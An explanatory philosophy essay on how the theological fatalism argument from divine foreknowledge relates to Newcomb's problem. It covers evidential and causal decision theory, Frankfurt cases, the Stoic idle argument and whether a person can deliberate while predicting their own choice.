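# Divine Foreknowledge and Decision Theory: How to Choose, Commit and Bargain When You Can Be Predicted

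## What do divine foreknowledge and Newcomb's problem have in common?

Many religious traditions hold that God knows everything that will happen, including every choice anyone will make. This knowledge is called divine foreknowledge, and theologians and philosophers have argued for centuries over whether people can choose freely if God has it. Newcomb's problem is a much younger puzzle from decision theory, the study of rational choice. In it, a being with a superb record of forecasting people's choices has already filled a box with money or left it empty, depending on what it expects you to do. You must decide whether to take only that box or also take a small sure prize.

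Both problems involve a predictor, meaning any being or system that forecasts an agent's choice before the agent makes it. The difficulty is that the forecast is already in the past when the agent chooses, yet it matches, or almost certainly matches, that choice.

### The argument for theological fatalism

Theological fatalism is the thesis that infallible foreknowledge of an act makes the act unavoidable and therefore not free. "Infallible" means unable to be wrong, which is a stronger condition than never having been wrong. The thesis mainly threatens libertarian freedom, which a person has only if earlier causes do not determine their choice.

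The standard modern version, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foreknowledge and Free Will* (2004), uses a telephone. Suppose that your phone will ring at 9 tomorrow morning and that you will in fact answer it. Call a fact "now-necessary" if nobody can do anything about it any more, as with spilled milk. The argument then runs:

1. Yesterday God infallibly believed that you would answer the phone at 9 tomorrow.
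2. If something happened in the past, it is now-necessary that it happened.
3. So it is now-necessary that God had that belief yesterday.
4. Necessarily, if God believed yesterday that you would answer, then you will answer.
5. If one thing is now-necessary, and it necessarily brings a second thing with it, then the second is now-necessary too.
6. So it is now-necessary that you will answer.
7. If it is now-necessary that you will answer, you cannot do otherwise.
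8. So you cannot do otherwise than answer.
9. If you cannot do otherwise when you act, you do not act freely.
10. So you will not answer the phone freely.

Philosophers broadly agree that this argument, or something close to it, is valid, so anyone who accepts the premises has to accept the conclusion. Steps 4 and 7 only spell out definitions, and steps 3, 6, 8 and 10 follow from earlier steps. That leaves four premises to deny, and some philosophers have denied each of them. They are that God held an infallible belief yesterday (premise 1), that no one has control over any of the past (premise 2), that whatever the past guarantees is necessary in the same way the past is (premise 5), and that acting freely requires being able to do otherwise (premise 9).

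Aristotle raised an earlier version of this worry that did not involve God. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foreknowledge and Free Will* retells his example, in which two admirals are preparing for a sea battle tomorrow. If it is already true today that one of them will win, then nothing either does today seems to matter, and planning is futile. Aristotle seems to have answered that statements about such open matters are not yet true, which gives later philosophers one way to deny premise 1. In the sixth century, Boethius denied it in another way, by placing God outside time, so that God has no beliefs "yesterday". Aquinas adopted this solution. Augustine's answer arguably depends on denying premise 9. In the fourteenth century, William of Ockham rejected premise 2, holding that God's past beliefs about the future are not yet beyond our control. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia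 of Philosophy, the sixteenth-century theologian Luis de Molina, known for the doctrine that God knows what everyone would freely do in any circumstances, may have rejected premise 5.

The difficulty also arose outside Christianity. The Jewish philosopher Moses Maimonides (1135–1204) asked whether God knows that a certain person will be good or bad. If God knows, then the person must act that way, or else God's knowledge is imperfect. A similar question arises for Muslims, and the Qur'an leaves it unresolved. Jonathan Edwards, an eighteenth-century American Calvinist, used the argument instead of resisting it. As the University of Notre Dame's *Edwards' argument for the incompatibility of free will and divine foreknowledge* reconstructs it, Edwards reasoned that we have no choice about the past, that God's foreknowledge of our acts lies in the past, and that we therefore have no choice about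 what that foreknowledge guarantees. Edwards could accept this conclusion because he counted people as free when they can do what they want.

The present debate began when *Divine Omniscience and Voluntary Action* (Pike, 1965) argued that Boethius had seen a real danger but had not identified everything that produces it. Pike claimed that a certain set of doctrines about God and knowledge implies that if God exists, no human action is voluntary. In Pike's example, God has always believed that Jones will mow the lawn on Saturday. To be able not to mow, Jones would need the power to make God's belief false, to make it the case that God never held it, or to make it the case that whoever held it was not God. Pike thought that Jones could have none of these powers. The paper drew a great many replies, and most of the careful formulations now in use, including the telephone version, come from that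 exchange.

### Newcomb's problem

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, thought of the puzzle in 1960 but never published it. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard it from a mutual friend at Princeton at a cocktail party, and published it in 1969. He later called the occasion "the most consequential party I have attended" (Slate, *Thinking inside the boxes*, 2002).

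One box holds $1,000, and a second, closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the closed box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Before you choose, a being whose predictions you trust enormously has predicted what you will do. It put the million in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and left the box empty if it predicted that you would take both or decide by a coin toss. You know all of this, and the being knows that you know. Nozick put no figure on its accuracy, but so far as you know it has never been wrong about you.

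| | The being predicted one box | The being predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| You take only the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

One argument for taking both boxes is that the million is already in the closed box or it is not, and nothing you do now will change that. If it is there, taking both gets you $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it is not, taking both gets you $1,000 instead of nothing. Two-boxing leaves you $1,000 better off either way, so it "dominates" one-boxing, and choosing a dominated act seems foolish. Nozick strengthened the argument by giving the closed box a glass back, so that someone on the far side can see whether the money is there. Whatever this onlooker sees, if they wished you well, they would hope that you take both.

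The other argument weighs each payoff by how likely it is given what you choose. Craig (1987), in *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox*, works it through for a being that is right 90 percent of the time:

- Taking only the closed box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000.
- Taking both boxes: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000.

By this reckoning one-boxing wins by a wide margin, and the being need not be anything like 90 percent accurate. Let p be the chance that it predicts correctly, whichever choice you make. One-boxing has the higher expected value when

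p × 1,000,000 > (1 − p) × 1,001,000 + p × 1,000.

The right-hand side is 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p, so the condition is 2,000,000p > 1,001,000, or p > 0.5005. A predictor that is right more than 50.05 percent of the time, barely better than a coin toss, is therefore enough. For a small prize s and a large prize L, the threshold is ½ + s/(2L), so if the closed box could hold only $10,000, the predictor would have to be right more than 55 percent of the time. The calculation also assumes that you value money in proportion to its amount.

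They also assume that the being is equally good at spotting both kinds of chooser, which a high overall accuracy does not guarantee. Suppose that 99 people in 100 take one box, and that the being predicts "one box" every time. It will be right 99 percent of the time, and everyone who takes both boxes will get $1,001,000. The expected values depend on how often one-boxers find the million and how often two-boxers find nothing. If those two rates are a and b, one-boxing has the higher expected value only when a + b is more than 1.001. The philosopher Isaac Levi objected in 1982 that the usual statement of the problem leaves these rates open, and so does not settle which choice has the higher expected value. Craig replies that Nozick had already specified them by stipulating that everyone who took one box got the million and that all the "shrewdies" who took both got $1,000. Craig seems right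 about Nozick's wording, but Levi's objection applies to many later retellings, which give a single accuracy figure.

Defenders of one-boxing reply that dominance reasoning is safe only when your choice makes no difference to how probable each state is, and in Newcomb's problem it makes a great difference. Nozick had considered this rule and dropped it because of another case, which he retold in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, when Gardner gave him his *Scientific American* column to answer readers' letters. A man knows that his father was either S, who carried a gene for a fatal disease, or T, who did not. The gene also inclines people towards scholarship. The man would slightly prefer graduate school to a baseball career, whoever his father was. Should he play baseball because that would be evidence that he lacks the gene?

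In Craig's table, graduate school is worth −20 if S is the father and 100 if T is, while baseball is worth −25 and 95, so graduate school is better by 5 either way. If each career is 90 percent reliable as a sign of the matching father, the probability-weighted values are −8 for graduate school and 83 for baseball. Nozick called the reasoning that leads to baseball "perfectly wild", since the man's choice does not affect who his father was. He concluded that dominance fails only where an act influences the facts, not where it is merely evidence about them. Nozick admitted that the example is imperfect, because the man's liking for scholarship ought to be as good a sign of the gene as his choosing it. He also warned that a clear case cannot by itself decide an unclear one. Even so, he favored taking both boxes.

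Two rival theories of rational choice grew out of this disagreement. Evidential decision theory (EDT) says to choose the act that would be the best news about how things are and will be. It weights outcomes by their probability given the act, so it recommends taking one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05 percent. Causal decision theory (CDT) says to choose the act whose effects are expected to be best. Let q be your probability that the million is already in the closed box. Your choice has no effect on what is there, so CDT uses the same q for both acts. One-boxing is then worth 1,000,000q, and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000. The second sum is larger whatever q is, so a follower of CDT takes both boxes however good the predictor's record. Followers of CDT accept that they will probably leave with $1,000. When asked why two-boxers are not rich if they are so clever,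 the philosopher David Lewis replied that the riches in this game are reserved for the irrational.

Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, argue that the clash is only apparent because the two arguments belong to different games. In one game, you set the probability that you will take one box, and the being fixes how its forecast depends on your choice, so you should take one box. In the other, the being fixes the probability of each forecast, and you choose independently of it, so you should take both. They prove that nobody can play both games freely at once. For example, if the being's forecasts are better than chance, your choice and its forecast are correlated, so you cannot take both boxes with probability ¾ regardless of what it forecast. The proof explains why each side finds its own argument airtight. But someone facing the boxes still has to work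 out which game they are in, and EDT and CDT disagree about much the same thing.

People have never agreed on how to choose in Newcomb's problem. Nozick found that they split almost evenly, "with large numbers thinking that the opposing half is just being silly". Of the first 148 readers who wrote to *Scientific American*, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both. Another 13 thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, four held that such a predictor could not exist, and five proposed to cheat. Professional philosophers lean towards taking both. In a survey that David Bourget and David Chalmers published in 2014, 292 chose both boxes and 198 chose one, according to Creature and Creator's *Newcomb's Problem*, an essay on a personal website. Theists among them were slightly more likely to take one box.

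### How the two problems met

Newcomb's problem was linked to God from the beginning. Gregory Benford, who worked with Newcomb and often discussed the problem with him, recalls that Newcomb would take only the closed box because he saw no point in fighting a God-like being. According to lecture slides from TU Delft, *Newcomb's Problem of Free Will* (2010), Newcomb invented the problem to probe his own lapsed religious belief, but lecture slides are weak evidence of his motives.

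Nozick's 1969 paper suggested imagining a being from another planet. In Gardner's column in 1974, he wrote that the Being might be a graduate student from another planet who measures the state of our brains to test a theory of human psychology, or that "we may imagine that the Being is God."

The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov responded to the theological version. He wrote that he was a determinist, but that any human being worthy of the name would prefer free will if it could exist, so he would take both boxes without hesitation. He expected to find the closed box empty, and would give up the million for "a snap of the finger in the face of the Almighty". Anyone who took one box, he thought, would be showing a willingness to be a slave. This reason for two-boxing differs from the dominance argument. Asimov valued defiance at more than a million dollars, which changes the payoffs but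 leaves the puzzle as it was for anyone who just wants the money. It is also doubtful how much an act defies God if God foresaw it. Nozick remarked that nobody had written in to recommend one-boxing as the test of God's omniscience, even though taking only the closed box either wins the million or shows that the Being made a mistake.

Philosophers were meanwhile drawing fatalist conclusions from Newcomb's problem, and Craig collects several of these. In 1972 Maya Bar-Hillel and Avishai Margalit urged their readers to take one box and "join the millionaire's club", but they also held that the existence of such a predictor would be evidence against free choice. They thought the illusion of free choice would persist anyway, so that "one has to behave as if free choice exists". Don Locke argued in 1978 that once an infallible predictor has made its prediction, the chooser can no more depart from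 it than the predictor can take it back. This is the telephone argument with the predictor in God's place, since it infers a fixed choice from a fixed past and a forecast that cannot fail. Locke was less sure about a predictor that has merely been right every time so far. He thought its record gives you reason to believe either that you have no choice or that you have a freedom you are unlikely to exercise. The second possibility is far milder than fatalism, since we don't conclude that a lifelong teetotaller cannot order whisky just because he is unlikely to.

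George Schlesinger (1977), in *The Unpredictability of Some Human Choices*, argued that the virtually infallible predictor in Newcomb's problem is impossible. His argument used the well-wisher behind the glass, who sees what is in the boxes and always advises whatever is in your best interests. The well-wisher would tell you to take both boxes. If one-boxing were the right choice, following this advice would be against your interests, which contradicts the assumption that the well-wisher's advice always serves them. Schlesinger reasoned that a story that ends in contradiction must contain something impossible. Since placing two boxes in front of a player is plainly possible, he rejected the claim that the being is virtually infallible, which had only been inferred from its past successes. He thought this also showed that no infallible and omniscient predictor could exist.

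The contradiction is too weak to support the argument's conclusion, because it arises only if one-boxing and the well-wisher's advice are both correct, and hardly anyone who has taken a side believes that. A committed two-boxer agrees with the well-wisher and sees nothing impossible in the being. A one-boxer will say, as Craig does, that the well-wisher is wrong to hold the contents of the box fixed while imagining a different choice.

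In *Foreknowledge*, Dennis Ahern (1979) used a modified Newcomb problem to argue that neither Pike nor his opponents had settled whether foreknowledge and freedom are compatible, and that perhaps nobody ever would, because the issue is "inherently paradoxical". Craig sets out the reasoning. Suppose God has foreseen your choice. Either you have some control over what God believed in the past, without backward causation, or an otherwise free act stops being free merely because somebody foresaw it. Both options are hard to believe, but rejecting one commits you to the other. If you take only the closed box, you know that $1,001,000 is in front of you and that God's belief is "unalterably tucked away in the past". Yet you must also say that if you had taken both boxes, you would not have got that sum.

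Craig, who defends both foreknowledge and freedom and would take one box if the predictor were God, objects that Ahern stops too early. If assuming foreknowledge really leads to contradictory conclusions about freedom, the assumption is false, and Ahern should join Schlesinger in rejecting it. Craig's conclusion follows if Ahern has refuted both options. But if Ahern has shown only that both are hard to accept, one of them may still be true, and we should find out which of the two intuitions is mistaken.

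### Ability, advice and error

The telephone argument is about what you can do. It includes no payoffs and doesn't recommend an action, and if it is sound, you may have no choice to be advised about. Newcomb's problem starts from the assumption that you have a choice, and the question is how you should use it. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) stipulates that participants may have thought about the question before they enter the room, but are free to reconsider it and reach a different conclusion. An answer to either problem therefore doesn't settle the other. Showing that a foreseen person could have done otherwise doesn't establish whether to take one box or both, and two people who agree completely about free will can disagree about the boxes.

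The two problems also need different predictors. The fatalist argument needs a belief that could not have been mistaken, which step 4 supplies. For a forecaster that is right 99 times in 100, step 4 is false, so the argument fails. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that anyone's foreknowledge raises the old puzzle, not only God's, because nobody can know something false. If your wife knows that you will have tea tomorrow, you will have it. But her belief doesn't stop you from ordering coffee, and if you did, that would only show that she hadn't known.

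Newcomb's problem still arises when the predictor is fallible. At 51 percent accuracy, one-boxing has an expected value of $510,000 and two-boxing $491,000, while the dominance argument for taking both boxes is just as strong. Wolpert and Benford call the stipulation of perfect prediction a red herring and report that Newcomb himself did not insist on it. Recent statements of the problem, such as the one in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026), require only high accuracy.

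The two problems are most alike when the predictor is infallible. The outcomes in which it errs, $0 and $1,001,000, are then impossible, leaving only $1,000,000 and $1,000. Levi thought the ordinary version had no answer, but he agreed that one should take only one box if the predictor never errs. Lewis would have taken both boxes even then.

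## Does being predicted make a choice unfree or deliberation pointless?

The telephone argument fails when the predictor can be wrong, as it can in most versions of Newcomb's problem. Applying the argument to such a predictor shows where it fails and what threat to freedom remains.

### A predictor that is right 99.9 percent of the time

Suppose a machine forecasts people's choices and 999 of every 1,000 forecasts come true. Yesterday it printed a card forecasting that you would answer the phone at 9 tomorrow morning. The printing is in the past and nobody can change it, so it is now-necessary that the machine made this forecast. So far the argument is as good as it was for God's foreknowledge.

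For the machine, the argument fails at step 4. In God's case, that step was that, necessarily, if God believed you would answer, you will. The strongest true version for the machine is that if it forecast that you would answer, there is a 99.9 percent chance that you will. Step 5 transfers necessity from one event to another only if the first cannot happen without the second. But the card can exist without your answering the phone, and about one card in 1,000 is wrong. The past forecast is still fixed, but it doesn't guarantee the act, so nothing follows about what you can do.

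An outcome that a fixed past makes 99.9 percent likely need not be now-necessary, so a fatalist cannot rely on a looser rule that says it is. If you bought one of 1,000 lottery tickets yesterday, nobody can change that fact, and it makes you 99.9 percent likely to lose, but you may still win. Selling a million tickets would lower your chances without making winning impossible. Likewise, a more accurate machine brings you no closer to being unable to act otherwise.

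The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes the whole puzzle to a logical error. It is necessary that whatever anyone knows will happen does happen, but it doesn't follow that whatever anyone knows will happen is necessary. This answers careless versions of the argument, but *On Augustine's Way Out* (Hunt 1999) shows why it doesn't answer the careful version. An act that merely follows from something else has only "hypothetical" necessity. The fatalist adds that God's belief is beyond anyone's control because it is past, and that the act inherits this stronger, "absolute" necessity from the belief. This addition strengthens the argument when the believer is infallible, but makes no difference in the machine's case, because the card doesn't guarantee anything.

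That still doesn't show that you are free. Perhaps earlier causes determined what 999 people in 1,000 would do, and the machine failed only with the one person whose choice was a fluke. The other 999 would then lack libertarian freedom, even though no forecast had constrained them. Any remaining threat to freedom comes from whatever made the forecasts possible.

### The causes behind the forecast

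Todd (2022), in *Foreknowledge requires determinism*, argues that this was the real threat even in God's case. Pike had claimed that his argument would be unaffected if nothing caused Jones to mow. Todd agrees that none of the premises mentions causes, but thinks Pike should never have made that claim. If Jones is deciding whether to sit and nothing causes him to decide either way, then adding that God has always believed he will sit changes nothing about Jones or his surroundings. It is hard to see, then, what stops him from deciding to stand. Craig calls such a constraint "unintelligible".

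Todd turns the complaint into a general rule. Conditions can make you unable to perform a basic act, such as trying to raise your hand, only if they are part of the cause of what you do, or might become part of it if you were about to do something else. He limits the rule to basic acts because logic alone can rule out more complicated ones. For example, logic rules out being in two monogamous relationships at once, but not trying to be.

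Three claims then cannot all be true:

- The fatalist argument shows that infallible foreknowledge rules out the ability to do otherwise.
- An infallible being could know what people will do even when no earlier causes determine it.
- Only causes, whether at work or standing by, can take away the ability to do otherwise.

Pike, John Martin Fischer and Hunt accept the first two claims, so they have to reject the rule about causes. Craig and T. Ryan Byerly accept the rule and reject the fatalist argument. Todd accepts both the argument and the rule, and concludes that nobody could infallibly foresee an undetermined act. On his view, God's belief and your act are both effects of the same determining causes, and those causes make you unfree. The belief is only evidence that you are unfree, just as a textbook is evidence that hydrogen has atomic number 1 but doesn't make it so.

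This has the same structure as Nozick's story of a gene that causes both a disease and a taste for scholarship. In both cases, an act and a fact about the past are correlated because something earlier caused both. Anyone who accepts Todd's diagnosis and thinks Nozick's man should ignore the gene has some reason to take both boxes, even when God is the predictor.

Todd reaches his conclusion by ranking how plausible the three claims are. He is surest of the rule about causes and least sure that anyone could foresee undetermined acts. He says he would give up the fatalist argument if he had to accept such foresight. Balaguer and Chan (2025), in *How We Could Have Libertarian Free Will*, argue that such foresight is possible. They rely on eternalism, the view that past, present and future all exist equally, and hold that God could then know infallibly what people will freely do. If they are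 right, Todd must, by his own ranking, reject the argument he set out to explain.

Fischer and Ryan Wasserman both replied to Todd in 2025, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection they share. It starts from the philosopher Carl Ginet's remark that "freedom is the freedom to add to the given past". On this view, you are able to do something if your doing it could be added to everything that has already happened. If God's infallible belief that Jones will sit is already part of the past, Jones's standing cannot be added to it. That alone makes him unable to stand, even if nothing pushes him into the chair. Todd had found a similar idea in Fischer's earlier work unsatisfying. Suppose that Jones is in chains and someone asks how they keep him from standing. The chains would have to be absent if he stood, but this doesn't explain how they hold him down.

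The disagreement is about whether an inability always needs that sort of explanation, and it is hard to see what could settle it. But it doesn't matter in the case of the fallible machine. You could add letting the phone ring to a past that contains the card, because the machine would then just have been wrong. So the card leaves you free by Ginet's standard, and also by Todd's, because it plays no part in causing what you do. Only the causes behind the card could threaten your freedom, and a 99.9 percent success rate is much weaker evidence that those causes determine your choice than infallibility would be. Habits and preferences could make someone that predictable without determining every choice.

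### Foreknowledge and determinism

If those causes do determine the choice, an argument much like the fatalist's applies. Peter van Inwagen's Consequence Argument starts from determinism, the thesis that the laws of nature and the distant past together guarantee everything that happens. Nobody has any say over the laws or over what happened before they were born, so nobody has any say over what these guarantee, including their own present acts. Hunt (2017), in *John Martin Fischer on the Puzzle of Theological Fatalism*, compares this argument with the telephone argument. In his comparison, God's beliefs of a hundred years ago take the place of the state of the world a hundred years ago, and God's infallibility takes the place of the laws.

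Both arguments need a rule for inferring that nobody has control over one fact from their lack of control over others, and van Inwagen's first version was too strong. It implied that if nobody has a choice about either of two facts, nobody has a choice about their both being true. Thomas McKay and David Johnson published counterexamples in 1996. Suppose that nobody tosses a certain coin, although you could have. You had no choice about its not landing heads, since you couldn't have made it land that way, and likewise for tails. Yet you did have a choice about its landing neither way up, because you could have tossed it. Under the repaired rule, if nobody has a choice about one fact, and that fact necessitates a second, then nobody has a choice about the second. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this rule appears to have no counterexamples. It doesn't apply to a forecast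 that could be wrong.

Despite the parallel, a person can accept one argument and reject the other. In *Three fixity principles*, Pruss (2025) points to an ambiguity in the idea that you could not have decided otherwise if the history behind your decision necessitated it. That history might include everything earlier in time, or only what came earlier in the chain of causes. The state of the world a hundred years ago is part of the history in both senses. God's earlier belief is part of the temporal history, but it isn't part of the causal history if it had no influence on you. Someone who thinks that only the causal history matters can therefore believe that determinism threatens freedom without believing that foreknowledge does.

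Determinism would also threaten freedom just as much if nobody ever predicted anything. A good predictor may reveal that your choices are determined, but removing it would not restore any freedom that determining causes had taken away.

Many philosophers think people can be free even if determinism is true. As *No Easy Compatibilism* explains, those who say that a determined person could still have done otherwise have usually denied either that the past is fixed or that the laws are, and many other philosophers find these denials too hard to accept. Christian List proposes instead that physics may allow only one future while several remain open at the level of people and their reasons. On this view, a machine that scanned every particle in your brain might predict your choice perfectly, even though you had more than one option as an agent.

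### Would other answers to fatalism help against a machine?

The fatalist argument fails at step 4 if the predictor is a fallible machine. The more interesting case is an infallible predictor that exists in time but is not God. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such a being, called Gud, which we can picture as a machine. Ockham's solution and its modern descendants rely on the idea that a past forecast can depend on a later choice, which the next section discusses. The other answers to the argument don't use this idea.

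One reply is that there are no truths yet about what people will freely do, so there was nothing for God to believe yesterday. Arthur Prior argued this in 1962, and Todd has since defended the view that all statements about undetermined future events are false. The view fits poorly with how people ordinarily talk. People who buy tickets for a hospital lottery assume it is already true that someone will draw a winner, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that they could accuse the hospital of lying if nobody did.

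The view may help with God's foreknowledge, but it does little to answer the argument when the predictor is a machine. God would not believe something that wasn't true, but a machine can print a card before the words on it are true. Infallibility then means that the card cannot turn out to be wrong. Step 4 becomes "necessarily, if the machine printed that you would answer, it will become true that you answer", and the rest of the argument goes through as before. To avoid the conclusion, a defender of the view would have to say that no machine could be infallible about free acts. That may well be true, but it denies that the machine is possible and leaves open whether you would be free if it existed.

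Boethius's answer, which places God outside time, removes yesterday's belief from the argument. Aquinas compared a timeless God's relation to events with the way the center of a circle is present to every point on its circumference. Linda Zagzebski, who shares some sympathy with this idea, has shown how to rebuild the argument without dates:

1. God timelessly knows that you will answer the phone.
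2. If something is in the timeless realm, it is now-necessary.
3. So it is now-necessary that God timelessly knows that you will answer.

The remaining steps follow the original. Her version is less compelling than the telephone argument, because everyone senses that the past can't be changed, while hardly anyone has firm intuitions about a timeless realm. Katherin Rogers holds that eternity is more like the present than the past, and so lacks the past's necessity.

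The appeal to timelessness doesn't work for a machine, which has to make its forecast on some date. It may not work even when God is the predictor in Newcomb's problem. Van Inwagen has pointed out that a timeless God could still put something into time, such as a stone slab inscribed with what van Inwagen will do on a certain morning in 2034. The slab would then be as much a part of the past as any other stone. The same would be true of God's million dollars, since the money is in the box before you choose, however God came to know your choice.

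Augustine's answer seems the most promising for a machine. He observed that remembering what someone did does not compel them to have done it, and argued that foreseeing what they will do doesn't compel them either. Hunt reads him as granting that what God foresees must happen, so you cannot do otherwise, but denying that this kind of necessity makes you unfree, because it doesn't force the will.

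Harry Frankfurt gave this thought its modern form in 1969. In Hunt's lawn-mowing version, a man named Black has secretly fitted Jones with a device that will make him decide to mow the lawn if he doesn't decide to on his own. Jones decides on his own, so the device does nothing. He apparently could not have decided otherwise, yet he seems fully responsible, because the device had no effect on what he did.

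Critics have found two weaknesses in such cases. Jones may still have had a small alternative, a "flicker of freedom", because he could have begun to decide differently and so set off the device. The device also needs some early sign of what he will decide. If the sign settles his decision in advance, a libertarian will say he was never free, and if it does not, he can still decide otherwise after giving it. Hunt argues that infallible foreknowledge avoids both problems, since God has always known the decision and needs no sign. He therefore thinks foreknowledge makes a better counterexample than Frankfurt's own.

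From this Hunt argues that the telephone argument fails whether or not it establishes step 8, "you cannot do otherwise". If it fails before step 8, it gives no reason to think that anyone is unfree. If it does establish step 8, it describes someone who cannot do otherwise because of a belief that plays no part in explaining the act. Hunt thinks such a person is plainly free, which makes the argument's premise that freedom requires alternatives false.

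Todd thinks the second horn is unstable. Hunt finds it absurd that a mere belief could make someone unfree in the sense that matters for responsibility, but he accepts that the same belief can take away every alternative they had. Todd argues that if a belief can do that, it is no longer absurd to suspect that it also takes away responsibility. In *On a theological counterexample to the principle of alternate possibilities* (2002), Hunt accepts that one of David Widerker's three objections to using foreknowledge as a counterexample is a serious difficulty, though "far from decisive".

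Hunt's reply doesn't require the predictor to be divine, so it would also cover an infallible machine that only watched. But Hunt also holds that determinism destroys freedom, because it puts the full explanation of your act outside you. If the machine makes its forecasts by reading causes that determine your choice, he would count you as unfree. His reply also gives a decision theorist less than they want. It lets other people praise or blame you for taking one box, but if taking one box was the only thing you could do, asking whether you should have taken both seems out of place.

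### The idle argument

Even people who are free may wonder whether there is any point in deliberating when the outcome is already settled. Ancient philosophers called this worry the idle argument, or lazy argument, and the earliest full statement to survive is in Cicero's *de Fato* (*On Fate*), written in 44 BC. According to the argument, whether or not you call a doctor, you will recover from an illness if you are fated to recover, and you will not if you are fated not to. One or the other is fated, so there is no point in calling a doctor.

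Cicero reports how the idle argument was answered by Chrysippus, the Stoic philosopher of the third century BC who did most to develop the school's theory of fate. Some events may be fated however people act, but others are "co-fated", meaning fated together with the acts that produce them. If Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, it doesn't follow that Oedipus will be born whether or not Laius sleeps with a woman. If Milo is fated to wrestle at Olympia, he still needs an opponent. Likewise, you may be fated to recover *by* calling the doctor. The idle argument goes wrong in the words "whether or not", because the fact that you will recover doesn't imply that you would have recovered without treatment.

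According to Gellius's *Noctes Atticae*, a second-century Roman miscellany, Chrysippus defined fate as an unalterable chain of circumstances but insisted that people control their own plans and decisions. He compared a person to a cylinder on a slope, which needs a push to start but keeps rolling because of its shape. Some later critics thought that a version of the idle argument could still work against the Stoics. *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022) finds most of the arguments in Alexander's book on fate unconvincing, but defends one of his versions of the idle argument.

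The idle argument against deliberating also fails in Newcomb's problem, even by the two-boxer's standards. The argument comes naturally there because the closed box is already full or already empty, but the amount you leave with still depends on which boxes you take. By the dominance argument, taking both boxes gets you exactly $1,000 more than taking only the closed one, whereas the idle argument implies that your choice makes no difference.

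Chrysippus's examples of co-fated events are not enough to defend one-boxing, because in those examples, the act helps to cause the outcome. The doctor helps to cure you, and Laius helps to produce Oedipus, but taking only the closed box does not put the million in it. A one-boxer needs the weaker idea that the act and the million come together, and has to explain why that is enough. Two-boxers accept that if the million is there, it would still be there if you took both boxes, but a one-boxer may deny this. Chrysippus shows that the claim needs an argument, because it is about what would have been the case if you had acted differently and doesn't follow merely from the fact that the million is there.

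His answer does apply to deliberation. Suppose the machine predicts that you will take one box because it predicts that you will think the problem through and reach that conclusion. Then your choice is co-fated with your thinking. It would be a mistake to reason that you will take one box whether or not you think about it, because if you weren't going to think about it, the machine might have predicted a different choice.

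### Predicting yourself

In the cases so far, you don't know what the forecast is. You can know that an infallible predictor has foreseen your choice without knowing what you will choose, and then you have as much to think about as anyone else. The situation seems different if you already know what you will choose, perhaps because the predictor has told you.

Richard Taylor argued in *Deliberation and Foreknowledge* (1964) that nobody can deliberate about whether to do something if they already know that they will do it, because deliberating is trying to make up your mind and they have nothing left to decide. He concluded that an omniscient God could not deliberate. Ginet made a similar argument in *Can the Will Be Caused?* (1962). He held that when you decide, you go from not knowing what you will do to knowing it, so nobody can know what their decision will be before they make it. He inferred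 that decisions cannot have causes, because if they did, you could in principle work out your own decision from its causes before making it. That inference looks weak, because a decision might have causes that other people can use to predict it, even if the person deciding cannot.

Open theists, who deny that God knows the whole future, have used Taylor's kind of reasoning against their opponents. They argue that if God simply knew everything that was going to happen, including his own acts, he could not use that knowledge to decide what to do. Hunt has replied in several papers that this argument relies on a false principle, that one cannot decide to do what one already knows one will do. Others, including Tomis Kapitan, have disputed his reply.

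An everyday case makes Hunt's denial easier to believe. A doctor who has always owned up to her mistakes discovers a new one, and knows from long experience that she will report it. She can still weigh the reasons for and against, and she will report it because of those reasons. Her forecast is good only because she responds to such reasons. Taylor could say that she is rehearsing a decision rather than making one, and if she is completely certain of the outcome, he has a point. But most of what people know about their own future choices is not completely certain, which leaves room for a change of mind.

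Decision theorists have a more exact version of the dispute, about whether you can assign probabilities to your own options while you are still choosing between them. Levi held that you cannot, a thesis often summed up as "deliberation crowds out prediction". One argument for it uses betting, because the most someone will pay for a bet is a standard measure of how probable they think an outcome is. Suppose you would normally order tea, which is worth $1 more to you than coffee. A ticket that pays $10 if you order coffee is worth buying at any price below $9, because you can order coffee and collect. A ticket that pays $10 if you order tea is worth buying at any price below $10. Read as probabilities, these prices give coffee a 90 percent chance and tea a 100 percent chance. The total is 190 percent, and the probabilities of two options that exclude each other can't add up to more than 100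 percent, so the prices don't measure probability.

Levi also argues that if you know which option is best and are certain that you will choose rationally, you must give every other option a probability of zero. In his view, an option you are certain not to take is no longer open to you. The only options left are the ones that the theory of rational choice recommends, so the theory has nothing to rule out.

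Alan Hájek answered in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) that rational people can and do assign probabilities to their own choices while deliberating. A bet that you will order coffee gives you a new reason to order it, so the bet changes the probability it was meant to measure. That makes bets a bad way to measure these probabilities, but the probabilities can still exist, just as water has a temperature even if a hot thermometer changes it. Levi's worry about certainty doesn't arise for someone who leaves a 1 percent chance of acting foolishly, because they still have all their options. Hájek's position seems stronger, since it would be strange if your opinion about what you will probably order disappeared when you opened the menu and came back when you closed it.

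In Newcomb's problem, self-prediction is hard to avoid. Let r be your probability that you will take only the closed box. If the machine is right 99.9 percent of the time about both kinds of chooser, your probability that the million is there should be

q = 0.999r + 0.001(1 − r) = 0.001 + 0.998r.

If you think you are as likely to take one box as two, q is 50 percent, and if you are 90 percent sure that you will take one, q is just under 90 percent. Estimating q is therefore, in effect, estimating how likely you are to take one box. CDT recommends taking both boxes whatever q is, so Levi's ban would not change its advice here. In problems where the better act depends on q, a follower of CDT would need some forecast of their own choice before making it.

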